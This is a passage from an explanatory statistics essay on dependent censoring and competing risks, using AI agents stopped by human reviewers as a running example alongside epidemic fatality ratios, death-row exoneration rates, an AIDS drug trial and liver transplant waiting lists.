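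*Clarifying the interpretation of subdistribution hazard ratios in competing-risk analyses* (2026) repeats the usual advice to use cause-specific hazards for questions about causes and the Fine–Gray model for questions about how many people will have the event. Young and colleagues accept that both kinds of hazard are useful for calculating risks, but argue that a ratio of hazards does not generally measure a causal effect, even in a randomised trial. This is because a hazard covers only the cases that have survived so far, and the treatment may have affected which ones those are. Suppose a safeguard prevents early failures on difficult tasks. More of those tasks then reach stage 3, which raises the stage 3 hazard even though the safeguard did no damage there. Comparing the total risk of failure with and without the safeguard avoids this problem.

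### Fatality rates in the middle of an epidemic

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate a case fatality ratio, the proportion of patients with a disease who eventually die from it. Partway through an epidemic, many patients have neither died nor recovered. Death and recovery are competing events, and the patients still in hospital are censored. These patients' outcomes become known within weeks, unlike those of stopped tasks, so epidemiologists can check their early estimates.

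The simplest estimate divides deaths by cases, which treats everyone still in hospital as a survivor. In the first few weeks of the global SARS outbreak in 2003, this method gave a fatality ratio of 3% to 5%. For Hong Kong it gave 5.3% on 17 April, according to *Estimating the case fatality ratio for COVID-19 using a time-shifted distribution analysis*, and the final figure was about 17%. Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues (2005) report in *Methods for Estimating the Case Fatality Ratio* that in the first week of April the outcome was still unknown for 86% of the Hong Kong cases they studied. As deaths among the unresolved cases were recorded, the ratio rose, and some people concluded that the virus was becoming more lethal.

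Another estimate divides deaths by deaths plus recoveries, leaving out patients still in hospital. This worked reasonably well for SARS in Hong Kong, probably because death and discharge both took 23 days on average. The estimate can be badly wrong when one outcome comes sooner than the other. *A novel cohort analysis approach to determining the case fatality rate*, a study of COVID-19, describes the ratio as very high at the start of an outbreak, when few patients have had time to recover. In Wuhan, 4 patients had died and 25 had recovered by 21 January 2020, giving an estimate of 14% (confidence interval 3.9% to 32%). *Real-time tentative assessment of the epidemiological characteristics of novel coronavirus infections*, the source of that estimate, warns that it would be too high if hospitals kept reporting deaths without a corresponding increase in reported recoveries.

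Ghani and colleagues proposed a competing-risks estimate, which uses the number of days since each patient's admission. It follows the same steps as the stage-by-stage sum above, once for death and once for recovery. Suppose this gives a 6% chance of having died and a 34% chance of having recovered by the longest stay observed so far. The other 60% is unresolved. If it eventually splits in the same proportions, the fatality ratio is 6/40, or 15%. Without that assumption, the ratio could be anywhere from 6% to 66%.

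They tested the three methods on 1,606 Hong Kong patients, of whom 14.2% eventually died. (The official figure was 17.2%, or 302 of 1,755, mainly because they excluded 124 people who caught SARS while in hospital for something else.) Deaths divided by cases was much too low early on. Deaths divided by known outcomes was reasonable at most dates, but on 16 April it was too low and its confidence interval did not include the eventual value. The competing-risks estimate was good from 30 April, when fewer than 40% of outcomes were unknown. Before that it was too low, and on 9 April its confidence interval did not include the eventual value either.

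The competing-risks method had modest success, and the simpler ratio of deaths to known outcomes did about as well. Neither could make up for the lack of known outcomes in early April. When more than 60% of outcomes are unknown, Ghani and colleagues recommend giving the range instead of a single estimate. The eventual ratio always lay inside the range, but the range stayed wide until very late in the epidemic. Ge and Sun (2020), in *Estimation of Coronavirus Disease Case-Fatality Risk in Real Time*, similarly found that early estimates for COVID-19 were biased under all three methods they compared in a simulation.

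A growing epidemic complicates the estimate further, because most patients have fallen ill recently and the slower deaths have not happened yet. *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019* corrected for this growth in its analysis of 24 early deaths in mainland China. The estimated average time from first symptoms to death was 18.8 days, but the interval ran from 15.7 to 49.7 days, so the data could not rule out that many deaths take much longer. Similarly, when an operator examines a log while many long tasks are still running, the failures recorded so far will mostly be the quick ones.

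Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *Host factors, inflammatory markers, and clinical outcomes of Naegleria fowleri meningoencephalitis* (2026) covers 200 patients with a brain infection caused by an amoeba. When the database closed, 61 had died, 73 had recovered and 66 were still in treatment. The fatality rate was 45.5% among patients with known outcomes, and 45.6% when the researchers filled in the missing outcomes using a score of how conscious each patient was. They took this agreement as a sign of minimal bias. But both figures assume that the 66 would fare like similar patients whose outcomes were known, so both could easily be wrong despite agreeing. The rate would be 30.5% if all 66 survived and 63.5% if they all died.

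## Can the data show whether interruptions were independent of failure?

No test of the log can check the assumption of independent censoring, because for any pair of failure and stopping times, however closely related, an independent pair would produce exactly the same data. The statistician David Cox noted this in 1959, and *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proved it for any number of competing causes.

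### Replacing the reviewers with a lottery

Suppose the reviewers of the 1,000 tasks are good at spotting trouble, and 120 of the 200 tasks they stop would have failed. Then q is 60%, and the failure rate without interruptions would be 15.9%.

Suppose a second operator has easier tasks and no reviewers. A lottery stops 10% of the tasks at the start of stage 1, 20% of those that reach stage 2 and 12.5% of those that reach stage 3, whatever the agent is doing. On the tasks the lottery doesn't stop, the agent fails 1% of the time in stage 1, 5% in stage 2 and 10% in stage 3, and it finishes as often as in the original table. Out of 1,000 tasks, the lottery stops 100. Of the other 900, 9 fail, 491 finish and 400 go on to stage 2, where the lottery stops 80, and so on. Apart from chance variation, the second operator's log is identical to the first's.

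| Stage | Stopped | Would have failed (skilled reviewers) | Would have failed (lottery) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 80 | 50 | 8 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| All stages | 200 | 120 | 15.4 |
| q | | 60% | 7.7% |
| Uninterrupted failure rate | | 15.9% | 5.4% |

Both logs contain the "stopped" column but not the two columns to its right. Aalen–Johansen gives 5.4% on either log, which is correct for the lottery but about a third of the true rate for the reviewers.

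The same trick works on any data. Take the simpler case of devices that can only fail or be stopped. Let f(t) be the hazard of failing at time t and c(t) the hazard of being stopped, both among devices still running. The share still running at time t is then

**R(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ [f(u) + c(u)] du)**

Failures occur at the rate f(t)R(t) and stops at the rate c(t)R(t), and the records contain nothing beyond these two rates. Now invent a failure time T′ and a stopping time C′, draw them independently of each other, and give them the distributions

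**P(T′ > t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ f(u) du) and P(C′ > t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ c(u) du)**

An invented device is still running at time t if its failure time and stop time are both later than t. Because the two times are independent, the probability of this is the product of the two expressions, which is R(t). Failures among the invented devices therefore occur at the rate f(t)R(t) and stops at the rate c(t)R(t), as in the real records. This holds for any true relationship between failing and being stopped, because the derivation doesn't depend on that relationship.

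Kaplan–Meier estimates the distribution of T′. This is the true failure distribution if the real stops were independent of failure. Otherwise, it is the failure distribution of an imaginary set of devices. Bedford and Meilijson (1995), in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, note that under mild conditions only one independent pair of failure and stopping times fits a given set of records, but many dependent pairs do. Willems, Beyhum and Van Keilegom (2025), in *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models*, call explanations that fit the same records "observationally equivalent".

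More data would not show whether interruptions were independent of failure, since Tsiatis already assumes that the analyst knows the observable rates exactly. A good fit does not show it either, because a model that assumes independence can always be made to agree with the data. Tsiatis complains that studies of competing causes of death often assume independence, find that the fitted model agrees with the data, and take this as encouraging.

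Confidence intervals don't show whether censoring was independent either. *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring* (2026) simulated data sets of 1,000 cases and compared the accuracy of two prediction models, using 95% intervals that assume independent censoring. The intervals contained the true difference in accuracy 95% of the time when censoring was independent, but 7% of the time when it was strongly dependent (a Kendall's tau of 0.6, on a scale from −1 to 1). With equally strong dependence in the other direction, they contained it 21% of the time.

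The theorem's 1975 proof makes no assumption about the shape of the failure-time distribution, so an analyst who is willing to assume a shape may be able to estimate the dependence, as *Bootstrap-Aggregated Method-of-Moments Estimation of the Copula Correlation Parameter for Marginal Survival Inference* (2026) points out. Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, give conditions under which recorded characteristics of the cases also make the dependence estimable. Roughly, some kinds of case must almost never be stopped, so that their failures are visible, and a fixed formula must link their hazards to those of the other cases. The answer then depends on the formula, and an operator whose reviewers watch every kind of task may have no cases like that.

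### Which way the estimate is wrong

The theorem doesn't say that stops are selective, only that the log can't rule it out. Knowledge of why people stop cases can at least suggest the direction of the error. The estimated failure rate is too low if the stopped cases were more dangerous than those that continued, and too high if they were safer. In the invented example,

**estimate − true rate = 20% × (7.7% − q)**

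The estimate is 1.5 percentage points too high if none of the stopped tasks would have failed, and 18.5 points too low if all of them would have. When failures are rare, the possible underestimate is typically much larger than the possible overestimate, because a low estimate can't be far above the true rate.

The better reviewers are at stopping dangerous tasks, the more they lower the estimated failure rate. Preventive maintenance causes the same problem, because competent engineers remove parts that look likely to break. In a small data set from Bedford and Meilijson, five components fail, at times 2, 4.5, 5, 7.5 and 7.8, and five others leave service at 1, 1.5, 3.1, 4.2 and 6.1. Kaplan–Meier estimates that 47.5% would fail by time 5. If each component was about to break when it left service, the true figure is 70%.

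Independence can be the most optimistic assumption. Suppose that machines leave service at a constant rate of 10 per 1,000 hours, that 3 of every 10 leave because they failed, and that the underlying hazard of failure is constant. Assuming independence gives a failure rate of 3 per 1,000 hours, the lowest rate consistent with the records. The true rate could be anything up to 10 per 1,000 hours.

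Other reasons for stopping can push the estimate up. An operator may stop agents that are going in circles to save money. If "failure" means a harmful action such as deleting records, many of these runs would have ended harmlessly, so assuming they had the same risk as the runs that continued overstates the failure rate. If failure includes not getting the job done, the same assumption understates it. Tsiatis gives an example of a large overestimate. Animals face two diseases, and those that die early from the second would have survived the first the longest. With one of his choices of parameters, 37% of animals would survive the first disease to age 10 if it were the only danger, but the calculation that assumes independence gives 14%.

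Doctors also consider prognosis when deciding whether to stop treatment. If they withdraw treatment from the patients least likely to recover, and a researcher censors those patients at withdrawal, the method assigns them the same outlook as the patients whom doctors kept treating. It therefore underestimates the risk of death under continued treatment. Most real logs probably contain several kinds of stops, and unless someone recorded the reasons, even the direction of the overall error may be unclear.

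### What indirect checks can show

An analyst can compare the recorded features of stopped and continued cases. Suppose that, among tasks reaching stage 2, 30% of the stopped ones involve a live database, compared with 10% of the others, and that database tasks fail more often when left to run. This is good evidence that the stops were selective and that the plain estimate is too low, unless some opposite selection cancels the effect. Adjusting for such features can remove this part of the error. Finding no difference is much less informative, because the reviewers may have reacted to something the log doesn't record, as doctors presumably reacted to the oxygen readings missing from the Dutch Covid-19 data. The lottery argument applies again among tasks with identical recorded features.

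A change in stopping policy is more informative, because it shows how some cases that people would previously have stopped turn out. Suppose the operator lets half of the 100 stage 1 stops run to the end. If the stops were effectively random, about 3 of those 50 tasks should fail. If 60% were going to fail, 30 should. An increase that large would be hard to miss, provided that the agent and the mix of tasks stayed the same. But reviewers told to stop fewer tasks will probably let through the least alarming ones, so three failures among those 50 would be very weak evidence about the 150 that they still stop.

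When neither check is available, an analyst can recalculate the results under several assumed strengths of dependence. *The C-index illusion* (2026) does this for hard-drive failures recorded by the storage company Backblaze, on the grounds that no test can show how strongly censoring depends on the risk of failure. It varies Kendall's tau, a measure of dependence, from 0 to 0.75. The accuracy measures change, but the model's score for ranking drives by risk stays near 0.80, where 0.5 would be chance, so the conclusion that the model can tell riskier drives from safer ones holds across this range. This method does not show which value of tau is right, and failure-rate estimates are usually more sensitive to tau than rankings are.

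### Innocent people on death row

Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) had to assume independent censoring in their study of American death sentences, *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, although they had good reason to think the assumption false. The event is exoneration, an official decision that clears a convicted person, and the interruption is removal from death row.

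Removal from death row matters because the threat of execution keeps people looking for mistakes. Prisoners there nearly always have lawyers, courts review their cases repeatedly, and officials are anxious not to execute an innocent person. Most of this effort ends when a court reduces the sentence to life in prison. Gross and colleagues found that the exoneration rate after removal was about one eighth of the rate on death row (interval 6% to 27%), so they asked what share of defendants would eventually be exonerated if everyone stayed under sentence of death.

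Between 1973 and 2004, courts sentenced 7,482 people to death. At the end of 2004 their situations were as follows:

| Status | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exonerated | 117 | 1.6% |
| Executed | 943 | 12.6% |
| Died on death row of other causes | 298 | 4.0% |
| Removed from death row, not exonerated | 2,675 | 35.8% |
| Still on death row | 3,449 | 46.1% |

Quoting 1.6% as the rate of false convictions would assume that every other conviction was correct, even those of people who had arrived on death row only a year earlier. The Kaplan–Meier analysis counts 107 of the exonerations as events, because the proceedings that led to them began while the person was under sentence of death. It censors everyone else when they leave death row or at the end of 2004. The estimated chance of exoneration within 21.4 years is 4.1%, with a 95% interval from 2.8% to 5.2%.

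Gross and colleagues accept independence for suicides, natural deaths and recent arrivals, but not for executions or resentencing. They expect executed prisoners to include fewer innocent people than those who stay, since scrutiny increases as an execution approaches. Censoring them therefore makes the estimate too high. They expect resentenced prisoners to include more innocent people, because judges and governors consider doubts about guilt when deciding whether to overturn or commute a sentence. Censoring this group makes the estimate too low. Because nearly three times as many people were resentenced as executed, Gross and colleagues conclude that the second error is larger and that 4.1% is a conservative estimate.

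Their sensitivity analysis puts numbers on this. After 21.4 years, and with removals in force, a defendant has an estimated 2.2% chance of having been exonerated, 23.8% of having been executed and 48.3% of having been resentenced. They assume that the executed prisoners would never have been exonerated and that the resentenced ones would have had twice the average chance:

**2.2% + 0 × 23.8% + (2 × 2.2%) × 48.3% = 4.3%**

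(They report 4.4%, presumably from unrounded figures, with an interval of 3.4% to 5.3%.) Any multiplier of at least 1.77 gives 4.1% or more.

The 2.2% average is low because so many people left death row before anyone could clear them, so assuming twice the average is less bold than it sounds. Doubling it gives 4.4%, about the same as the final estimate for all defendants. The break-even multiplier of 1.77 corresponds to a 3.9% chance, whereas Kaplan–Meier implicitly gives the executed and resentenced prisoners an average chance of 2.6%. If the executed prisoners had no chance of exoneration, then 4.1% is conservative only if the resentenced prisoners were about one and a half times as likely to be exonerated as Kaplan–Meier assumes.

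That is plausible, though the evidence for it is mostly anecdotes and statements by officials. The sharp fall in exonerations after removal doesn't show whether it is true, because the fall would occur either if lawyers stopped looking or if few of the resentenced prisoners were innocent.

The estimate also counts every exonerated defendant as innocent. Cassell (2018), in *Overstating America's Wrongful Conviction Rate*, objects that lists of exonerations include people who were probably guilty, such as defendants whom a second jury acquitted. He makes the same criticism of the Death Penalty Information Center's list, which Gross and colleagues used. They had already calculated that the rate falls to 3.7% if a tenth of the exonerated were guilty and to 3.3% if a fifth were. They knew of one such case, which had been reclassified.

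The calculation also has an error in the opposite direction, because it assumes that 21.4 years on death row is enough to clear every innocent person. At that point 216 people were still there. With so few left, one more exoneration among them would have raised the estimate by about 0.4 percentage points, which is as much as it would fall if a tenth of the exonerated were guilty. It seems likely that at least one of the 216 was innocent, so on this premise the case for calling the estimate conservative is fairly strong.

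Cassell's own estimate for violent crime is far lower, between 0.016% and 0.062%, but it covers robberies and assaults as well as murders, and most of those convictions come from guilty pleas. He argues that capital cases are unusual, and Gross and colleagues also refuse to apply their figure to other crimes. Estimates for capital cases are closer together. *Measuring Innocence* (Zalman and Norris, 2021), a review of studies of wrongful conviction, describes one that used DNA exonerations to estimate a rate of 3.3% among capital rape-murders of the 1980s, with a likely ceiling of 5%, though it rests on only 11 exonerations. An earlier study by Gross and O'Brien counted exonerations among people sentenced between 1973 and 1984, a group in which most exonerations had probably already happened, and found 54 in 2,394, or 2.3%. That count doesn't correct for people who left death row, so the rate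 should be lower than a corrected one.

Exonerations have continued since the 2014 study, which counted 143 from 1973 onwards. *Fatal Flaws* (2025), a report by the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation critical of the death penalty, puts the total at 200 or more. The newer total includes people sentenced after 2004, so it does not directly test the 4.1% estimate.

Without the independence assumption or a substitute for it, the 2004 figures are consistent with any rate of false conviction from 1.6% to 100%, even if every exonerated person was innocent. The failure rate for the invented tasks can be no higher than 23.9%, because the 761 tasks that finished are known not to have failed. Death row has no equivalent of finishing, because an execution, a life sentence or a death from illness closes the case without establishing that the person was guilty.

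## When can recorded information correct for selective interruption?

Suppose reviewers decide which tasks to stop partly from a warning flag, which the log records. If flagged tasks also fail more often, the stops are selective. But the flagged tasks that reviewers let continue may closely resemble the flagged tasks they stopped. If so, an analyst can use the outcomes of the continued tasks to estimate how the stopped ones would have ended.

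### Conditional independence

The assumption behind this comparison is that, among cases with the same recorded history, those that someone stops have the same future risk as those that continue. If H is everything the log contains about a case up to time s, then for every later time t,

**P(T ≤ t | stopped at s, H) = P(T ≤ t | T > s, H)**

This is the earlier definition of independent censoring with H added on both sides. *Treatment Effect Estimation in Causal Survival Analysis* (Voinot, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2025) calls it conditionally independent censoring. Under this condition, reviewers can be as selective as they like, provided that the log contains whatever they react to. As before, we can't confirm from the log that it does.

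H has to include every factor that affects both the stops and the failures. A factor that affects only the stops can be left out. For example, if one reviewer is stricter than another and tasks are assigned to them at random, adding the reviewer's name makes the estimate noisier without reducing its bias. H can include only information recorded before the decision to stop or continue. A note such as "about to delete customer records", written when a reviewer stops a task, explains the stop, but no continued task has such a note, so the analyst has nothing to compare it with.

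### Weighting the tasks that continued

To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the 1,000 tasks have a single review, at which the reviewers can see a warning flag. As before, there are 200 stops and 39 failures in total.

| | Tasks | Stopped | Continued | Failed | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 250 | 150 | 100 | 20 | 2.50 | 50.0 |
| Unflagged | 750 | 50 | 700 | 19 | 1.07 | 20.4 |
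| All | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 39 | | 70.4 |

Only 100 of the 250 flagged tasks continued, or 40%, so each one represents 1/0.4 = 2.5 flagged tasks. Each unflagged task that continued represents 750/700 = 1.07. The estimated number of failures without stops is therefore

**250 × 20/100 + 750 × 19/700 = 70.4**

The estimated uninterrupted failure rate is therefore 7.0%, compared with 4.9% (39/800) if the flag is ignored. The 7.0% rate implies that q is 15.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 4.8% to 9.2%, and most of its width comes from having only 100 flagged tasks to observe.

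This method is inverse probability of censoring weighting. Each continued case counts as one divided by its probability of not having been stopped, given its history. To see why it works, let Y be 1 if a task would fail when left to run and 0 otherwise, let R be 1 if reviewers let it continue, and let p(H) be the chance of continuing with record H. Among tasks with that record, a share p(H) continues. By assumption these fail at the same rate as all tasks with the record, so

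**E[RY/p(H) | H] = p(H) × P(Y = 1 | H) / p(H) = P(Y = 1 | H)**

Averaging over all the records gives the uninterrupted failure rate. When the records are empty, the method reduces to Kaplan–Meier. In the test of ten devices, the one that failed at 4 hours had an 8/9 chance of not having been stopped by then. Dividing its one-tenth share by 8/9 gives 0.1125, the same weight that Efron's procedure gave it.

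### Why the weights have to change over time

Most tasks run for a while before anything looks wrong. Suppose 100 tasks have identical records at the start. After stage 1, errors appear in the logs of 40 tasks, and reviewers stop 30 of these. The other 10 continue, and 5 of them fail. All 60 tasks without errors continue, and 3 of them fail.

An analyst who uses only the record from the start gives every task the same 70% chance of continuing and estimates 8/0.7 = 11.4 failures. But by the time the reviewers made their decisions, some tasks had errors. Those tasks had a 25% chance of continuing and the others had a 100% chance, so weights that account for these errors give 5 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 23 failures, about twice as many.

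With several reviews, the probability of not having been stopped is the product of the chances of getting past each review so far. A task with a 90% chance of getting past the first review and a 25% chance of getting past the second has a weight of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 during stage 1 and 1/(0.9 × 0.25) ≈ 4.4 during stage 2. If it fails in stage 1, its weight stays at 1.1 because it never reached the second review. Voinot and colleagues describe a version of Kaplan–Meier that recalculates the weights at every failure time and applies them to both the cases that fail and those still running.

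Stops that happen for unrelated reasons can be modeled separately. For instance, *Dynamic risk assessment by landmark modeling* uses one model for ordinary loss of contact with patients, based on their condition at the start, and another for treatment, based on measurements that change during follow-up. An operator could likewise model stops by alarmed reviewers separately from stops by users who end an agent's run because it has done enough.

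### Rules that leave nothing to compare

The derivation divides by p(H), so every kind of case must have some chance of continuing. This is called the overlap requirement. If an automatic rule stops all 250 flagged tasks, there are no completed flagged tasks to represent them, and the weight is 1/0. The same problem occurs if a monitor gives each task a risk score and stops every task that scores over 80. Conditional independence holds here because the log records the only reason for the stop, but the operator still can't estimate how the stopped tasks would have ended.

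Anyone designing a review process faces a trade-off. A strict written rule makes the reasons for stopping fully known but removes the comparison cases. If reviewers use their own judgement instead, there will be comparison cases, but the reviewers may act on things that nobody records.

Overlap can also be too thin to be useful. If reviewers stop 245 of the 250 flagged tasks, each of the remaining five has a weight of 50, and one extra failure among them raises the estimated rate by five percentage points. A common response is to cap the weights, which *Constructing inverse probability weights for marginal structural models* discusses as a trade-off between bias and precision. With a cap of 10, an extra failure would add only one percentage point, but the five tasks would then represent only 50 of the 250 flagged tasks, so the estimate would lean towards the safer, unflagged ones.

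Another response is to narrow the question. *Mitigating selection bias in organ allocation models*, a study of lung transplants in the United States, left out patients with almost no chance of receiving a transplant. These included people under five feet tall with restrictive lung disease, who rarely find a match because they need such small donor organs. The results apply only to the patients who remain. Shortening the period of interest can also help if nearly every case runs uninterrupted through the first hour but few do through the tenth.

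### Reasons that nobody recorded

Suppose the reviewers also read the agent's messages, which the log does not keep, and spot trouble as well as the skilled reviewers in the earlier comparison with a lottery. Then 120 of the 200 stopped tasks would have failed, and the true rate is 15.9%. Weighting by the flag still gives 7.0%, which closes about two points of the eleven-point gap between the 4.9% estimate and the true rate. The table would be identical if 7.0% were correct.

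A long list of recorded features can still have a gap, like the missing oxygen readings in the Dutch Covid-19 data. For AI agents, the missing information is most likely to be what the reviewer saw on the screen. Storing that, along with the time and stated reason for each stop, makes the assumption more believable, although the log still won't include a reviewer's experience or mood.

### Patients who changed drugs in an AIDS trial

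An early use of the method was in a trial of two drugs for preventing the return of a pneumonia common in people with AIDS. In *A Controlled Trial of Trimethoprim–Sulfamethoxazole or Aerosolized Pentamidine for Secondary Prophylaxis*, Hardy, Feinberg and colleagues (1992) randomly assigned 154 adults to daily trimethoprim–sulfamethoxazole and 156 to inhaled pentamidine every four weeks. After 18 months, the pneumonia had returned in an estimated 11.4% of the first group and 27.6% of the second, but survival did not differ significantly.

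Many patients did not stay on the drug they started with. In the first group, 27% switched to pentamidine, while only 4% of the pentamidine group switched to the other drug, partly because of the trial's rules for managing low white-cell counts. Comparing the original groups measures the effect of being assigned a drug, but may miss a survival benefit from staying on it.

In *Correcting for Noncompliance and Dependent Censoring in an AIDS Clinical Trial*, Robins and Finkelstein (2000) treated patients as censored when they first stopped or switched their assigned drug. They weighted the remaining patients using health measurements taken during the trial, since people who change drugs may be in worse health than those who don't. The weighted analysis gave evidence that trimethoprim–sulfamethoxazole improves survival.

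That conclusion is less secure than the result on pneumonia, which follows directly from the random assignment. It requires the trial to have measured whatever made patients and doctors change drugs. It also requires overlap, meaning that some similar patients must have stayed on the drug to represent those who stopped. A rule that took every patient with a very low white-cell count off the drug would have left nobody to represent them.

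### Deaths on transplant waiting lists

Once a patient receives a liver transplant, we can no longer observe how long they would have lived without it. Of the 9,868 patients with cirrhosis in *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources*, 4,998 eventually received a transplant and 3,013 died before receiving one.

Eurotransplant, which allocates organs across several European countries, gives priority to patients with high MELD scores. The score combines three blood measurements to predict death within 90 days on the waiting list. De Ferrante, van Rosmalen and colleagues studied 13,274 patients with cirrhosis listed between 2007 and 2019 (*Revising model for end-stage liver disease from calendar-time cross-sections*, 2024). Within 90 days of joining the list, 11.8% of those with the lowest scores (6 to 14) had received a transplant, compared with 65.3% of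 those with the highest (36 to 40).

Earlier revisions of the score treated transplants as independent censoring among patients with the same measurements at the start. But a patient whose measurements later worsen is more likely both to die and to be offered a liver. Adding the later measurements to the prediction would not solve this, because they worsen as part of dying and nobody has them when making the prediction. De Ferrante and colleagues used the later measurements only to estimate each patient's chance of staying on the list. They calculated one weight for transplants and another for removal from the list for other reasons, then multiplied the two.

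| MELD score | Estimated 90-day risk of death, unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.3% | 12.2% |
| 25 | 25.1% | 30.8% |
| 30 | 53.8% | 64.9% |
| 35 | 87.2% | 94.9% |

De Ferrante and colleagues describe the increase as about ten percentage points, which is true for scores near 30 but not for a score of 20. The weights barely changed how the model ranked patients, but they matter in practice because Eurotransplant uses the absolute risks to decide how much priority to give patients with other liver diseases. One would expect an increase if the sickest patients leave the list first. Its size is hard to verify because nobody can observe a waiting list without transplants, and de Ferrante and colleagues note that it is unclear how to check such predictions against outcomes.

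### Predicting the failures instead of the stops

An analyst can also model which tasks fail instead of which tasks reviewers stop. Among the tasks that continued, 20% of the flagged ones and 2.7% of the unflagged ones failed. Applying these rates to the 150 flagged and 50 unflagged tasks that were stopped gives 150 × 20% + 50 × 2.7% = 31.4 failures. Adding the 39 observed failures brings the total to 70.4, the same as the earlier estimate.

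The two methods agree exactly because a yes/no flag leaves nothing to model. With dozens of recorded features, hardly any two tasks have the same history, so the analyst needs a regression or a machine-learning model to predict either the stops or the failures, and the two methods can then give different answers. An outcome model also gives an estimate where there is no overlap, which is dangerous because that estimate looks like any other. If failures rise steadily with a monitor's risk score up to the threshold of 80, the model will extend the trend to a score of 95, although no task with that score ever continued.

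A combined estimator uses both models. It starts with the predicted chance of failure for every task, m(H), and then corrects the predictions using the weighted errors among the tasks that continued:

**estimate = average of m(H) + R × (Y − m(H)) / p(H)**

Suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts a 5% chance of failure for every task, or 50 failures in all. Among the flagged tasks that continued, it predicted 5 failures, but 20 failed. Among the unflagged tasks that continued, it predicted 35 failures, but 19 failed. With the correct weights, the estimate is 50 + 2.5 × 15 − 1.07 × 16 = 70.4 failures. Suppose instead that the outcome model is right but the analyst wrongly gives every continued task a weight of 1.25. The predictions add up to 70.4 and the errors in each group add up to zero, so the wrong weight does not change the estimate. If the outcome model and the weights are both wrong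 in these ways, the estimate falls to 48.75 failures, or 4.9%.

Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust because, with enough data, it needs only one of the two models to be correct. *Estimating treatment duration effects via clone-censor-weight* (2026) applies this approach to the length of breast cancer treatment. In simulations by Voinot and colleagues, combined estimators generally performed well when a model was wrong, while flexible methods that assume no particular formula needed large samples. Double robustness protects against choosing the wrong formula for the recorded features, but not against missing information. If the reviewers read messages that nobody stored, both models lack that information and the combined estimate is wrong too.

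### When the assumption is only partly right

Real reviewers probably react partly to the flag and partly to information missing from the log. *Estimation of the failure time distribution in the presence of informative censoring* (Scharfstein and Robins, 2002) proposed adjusting for what is recorded, then varying the assumed strength of any remaining dependence between interruption and failure. More recent work has looked for versions that are easier to interpret.

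Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness*, assume that some of the missing outcomes depend only on the record and that the others also depend on something unrecorded. The analyst chooses δ, the share of the second kind, and τ, how many times riskier those cases are than comparable cases with known outcomes. If both values are the same for flagged and unflagged tasks, the invented example gives

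**uninterrupted rate = 7.0% + δ × (τ − 1) × 3.1%**

The 3.1% comes from the 31.4 failures estimated among the stopped tasks. If half the stops have unrecorded reasons and those tasks are twice as risky, the rate is 8.6%. If all the stops have unrecorded reasons and the tasks are three times as risky, it is 13.3%. In a hypothetical drug study by Rubinstein and colleagues, with about 20% of outcomes missing, the drug's effect on risk could be from −6 to 34 percentage points. Assuming that risk differed by at most a factor of three, in either direction, between people with missing outcomes and people with recorded ones narrowed the range to between 4 and 28 points, enough to show that the drug raised the risk.

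Researchers can also work backwards to find how badly the assumption would have to fail before a conclusion changed. *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2025) recommends this when researchers suspect that dropout depends on prognosis. The invented agent's failure rate would reach an operator's limit of 10% if the stopped tasks were 1.9 times as risky as comparable tasks that continued. That margin is thin because reviewers are supposed to find the risky tasks. *Targeted Data Fusion for Region-Specific Survival Effects* (2025), an analysis of HIV prevention trials, applies the same reasoning to hazards by changing participants' assumed risk of infection after they leave the study and recalculating the result.

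Outside knowledge can limit how far the assumption might fail. In *Assessing the robustness of heterogeneous treatment effects in survival analysis*, Wang, Frauen and colleagues (2025) show how to calculate the width of the range for average survival under a treatment. They multiply the share of patients who drop out by the longest average survival those patients could plausibly have afterwards. They cite lung cancer trials in which patients typically lived no more than two to five months after leaving. If 40% drop out and the analyst assumes they survive at most three months on average, the range is 1.2 months wide.

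Many new methods still assume that unrecorded factors do not influence censoring. *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (2026), for example, allows these factors to influence who receives a treatment but not who is censored, which avoids the need for a second sensitivity analysis.

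## What follows if nothing is assumed about the interrupted cases?

Even with no assumption about the stopped cases, the log puts limits on the uninterrupted failure rate. That rate equals the observed rate plus the share interrupted times q, and q cannot be below 0 or above 100%. Setting q to each of these values in turn gives the worst-case bounds:

**observed rate ≤ uninterrupted rate ≤ observed rate + share interrupted**

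Counting every stopped task as a non-failure gives a failure rate of 3.9% for the 1,000 tasks, and counting every one as a failure gives 23.9%. Each is a poor estimate by itself, but the true rate must lie between them, provided that the tasks nobody stopped would end the same way without reviewers.

Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, derived these bounds for any outcome that is missing for part of a sample. Their width is the share of cases with a missing outcome, here 20 percentage points, regardless of the sample size or which outcome is measured. If the operator wanted to estimate the share of the 1,000 tasks that would have led to a customer complaint, and knew nothing about the stopped ones, that range would also be 20 points wide.

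Outcomes measured on a scale with no upper limit are harder to bound. Suppose the operator wants to know how many mistakes the agent makes per task. The average has no upper bound, because a single stopped task could have contained any number of mistakes. But Manski (1992) explains in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* that the median is bounded whenever more than half the outcomes are known. If 80% are known, the median lies between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the mistake counts for tasks that nobody stopped.

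### Why the log cannot narrow the range

Bounds are sharp if every value between them is compatible with the data and the assumptions. The worst-case bounds meet this definition. For any rate r from 3.9% to 23.9%, the share q = (r − 3.9%)/20% is between 0 and 1. If the unstopped tasks end as recorded and a share q of the stopped ones would have failed, the uninterrupted rate is r. The log is the same whatever q is, because the reviewers stop these tasks before anyone can see how they end, so no analysis of the log can rule out r. For example, a rate of 10% requires that 61 of the 200 stopped tasks would have failed.

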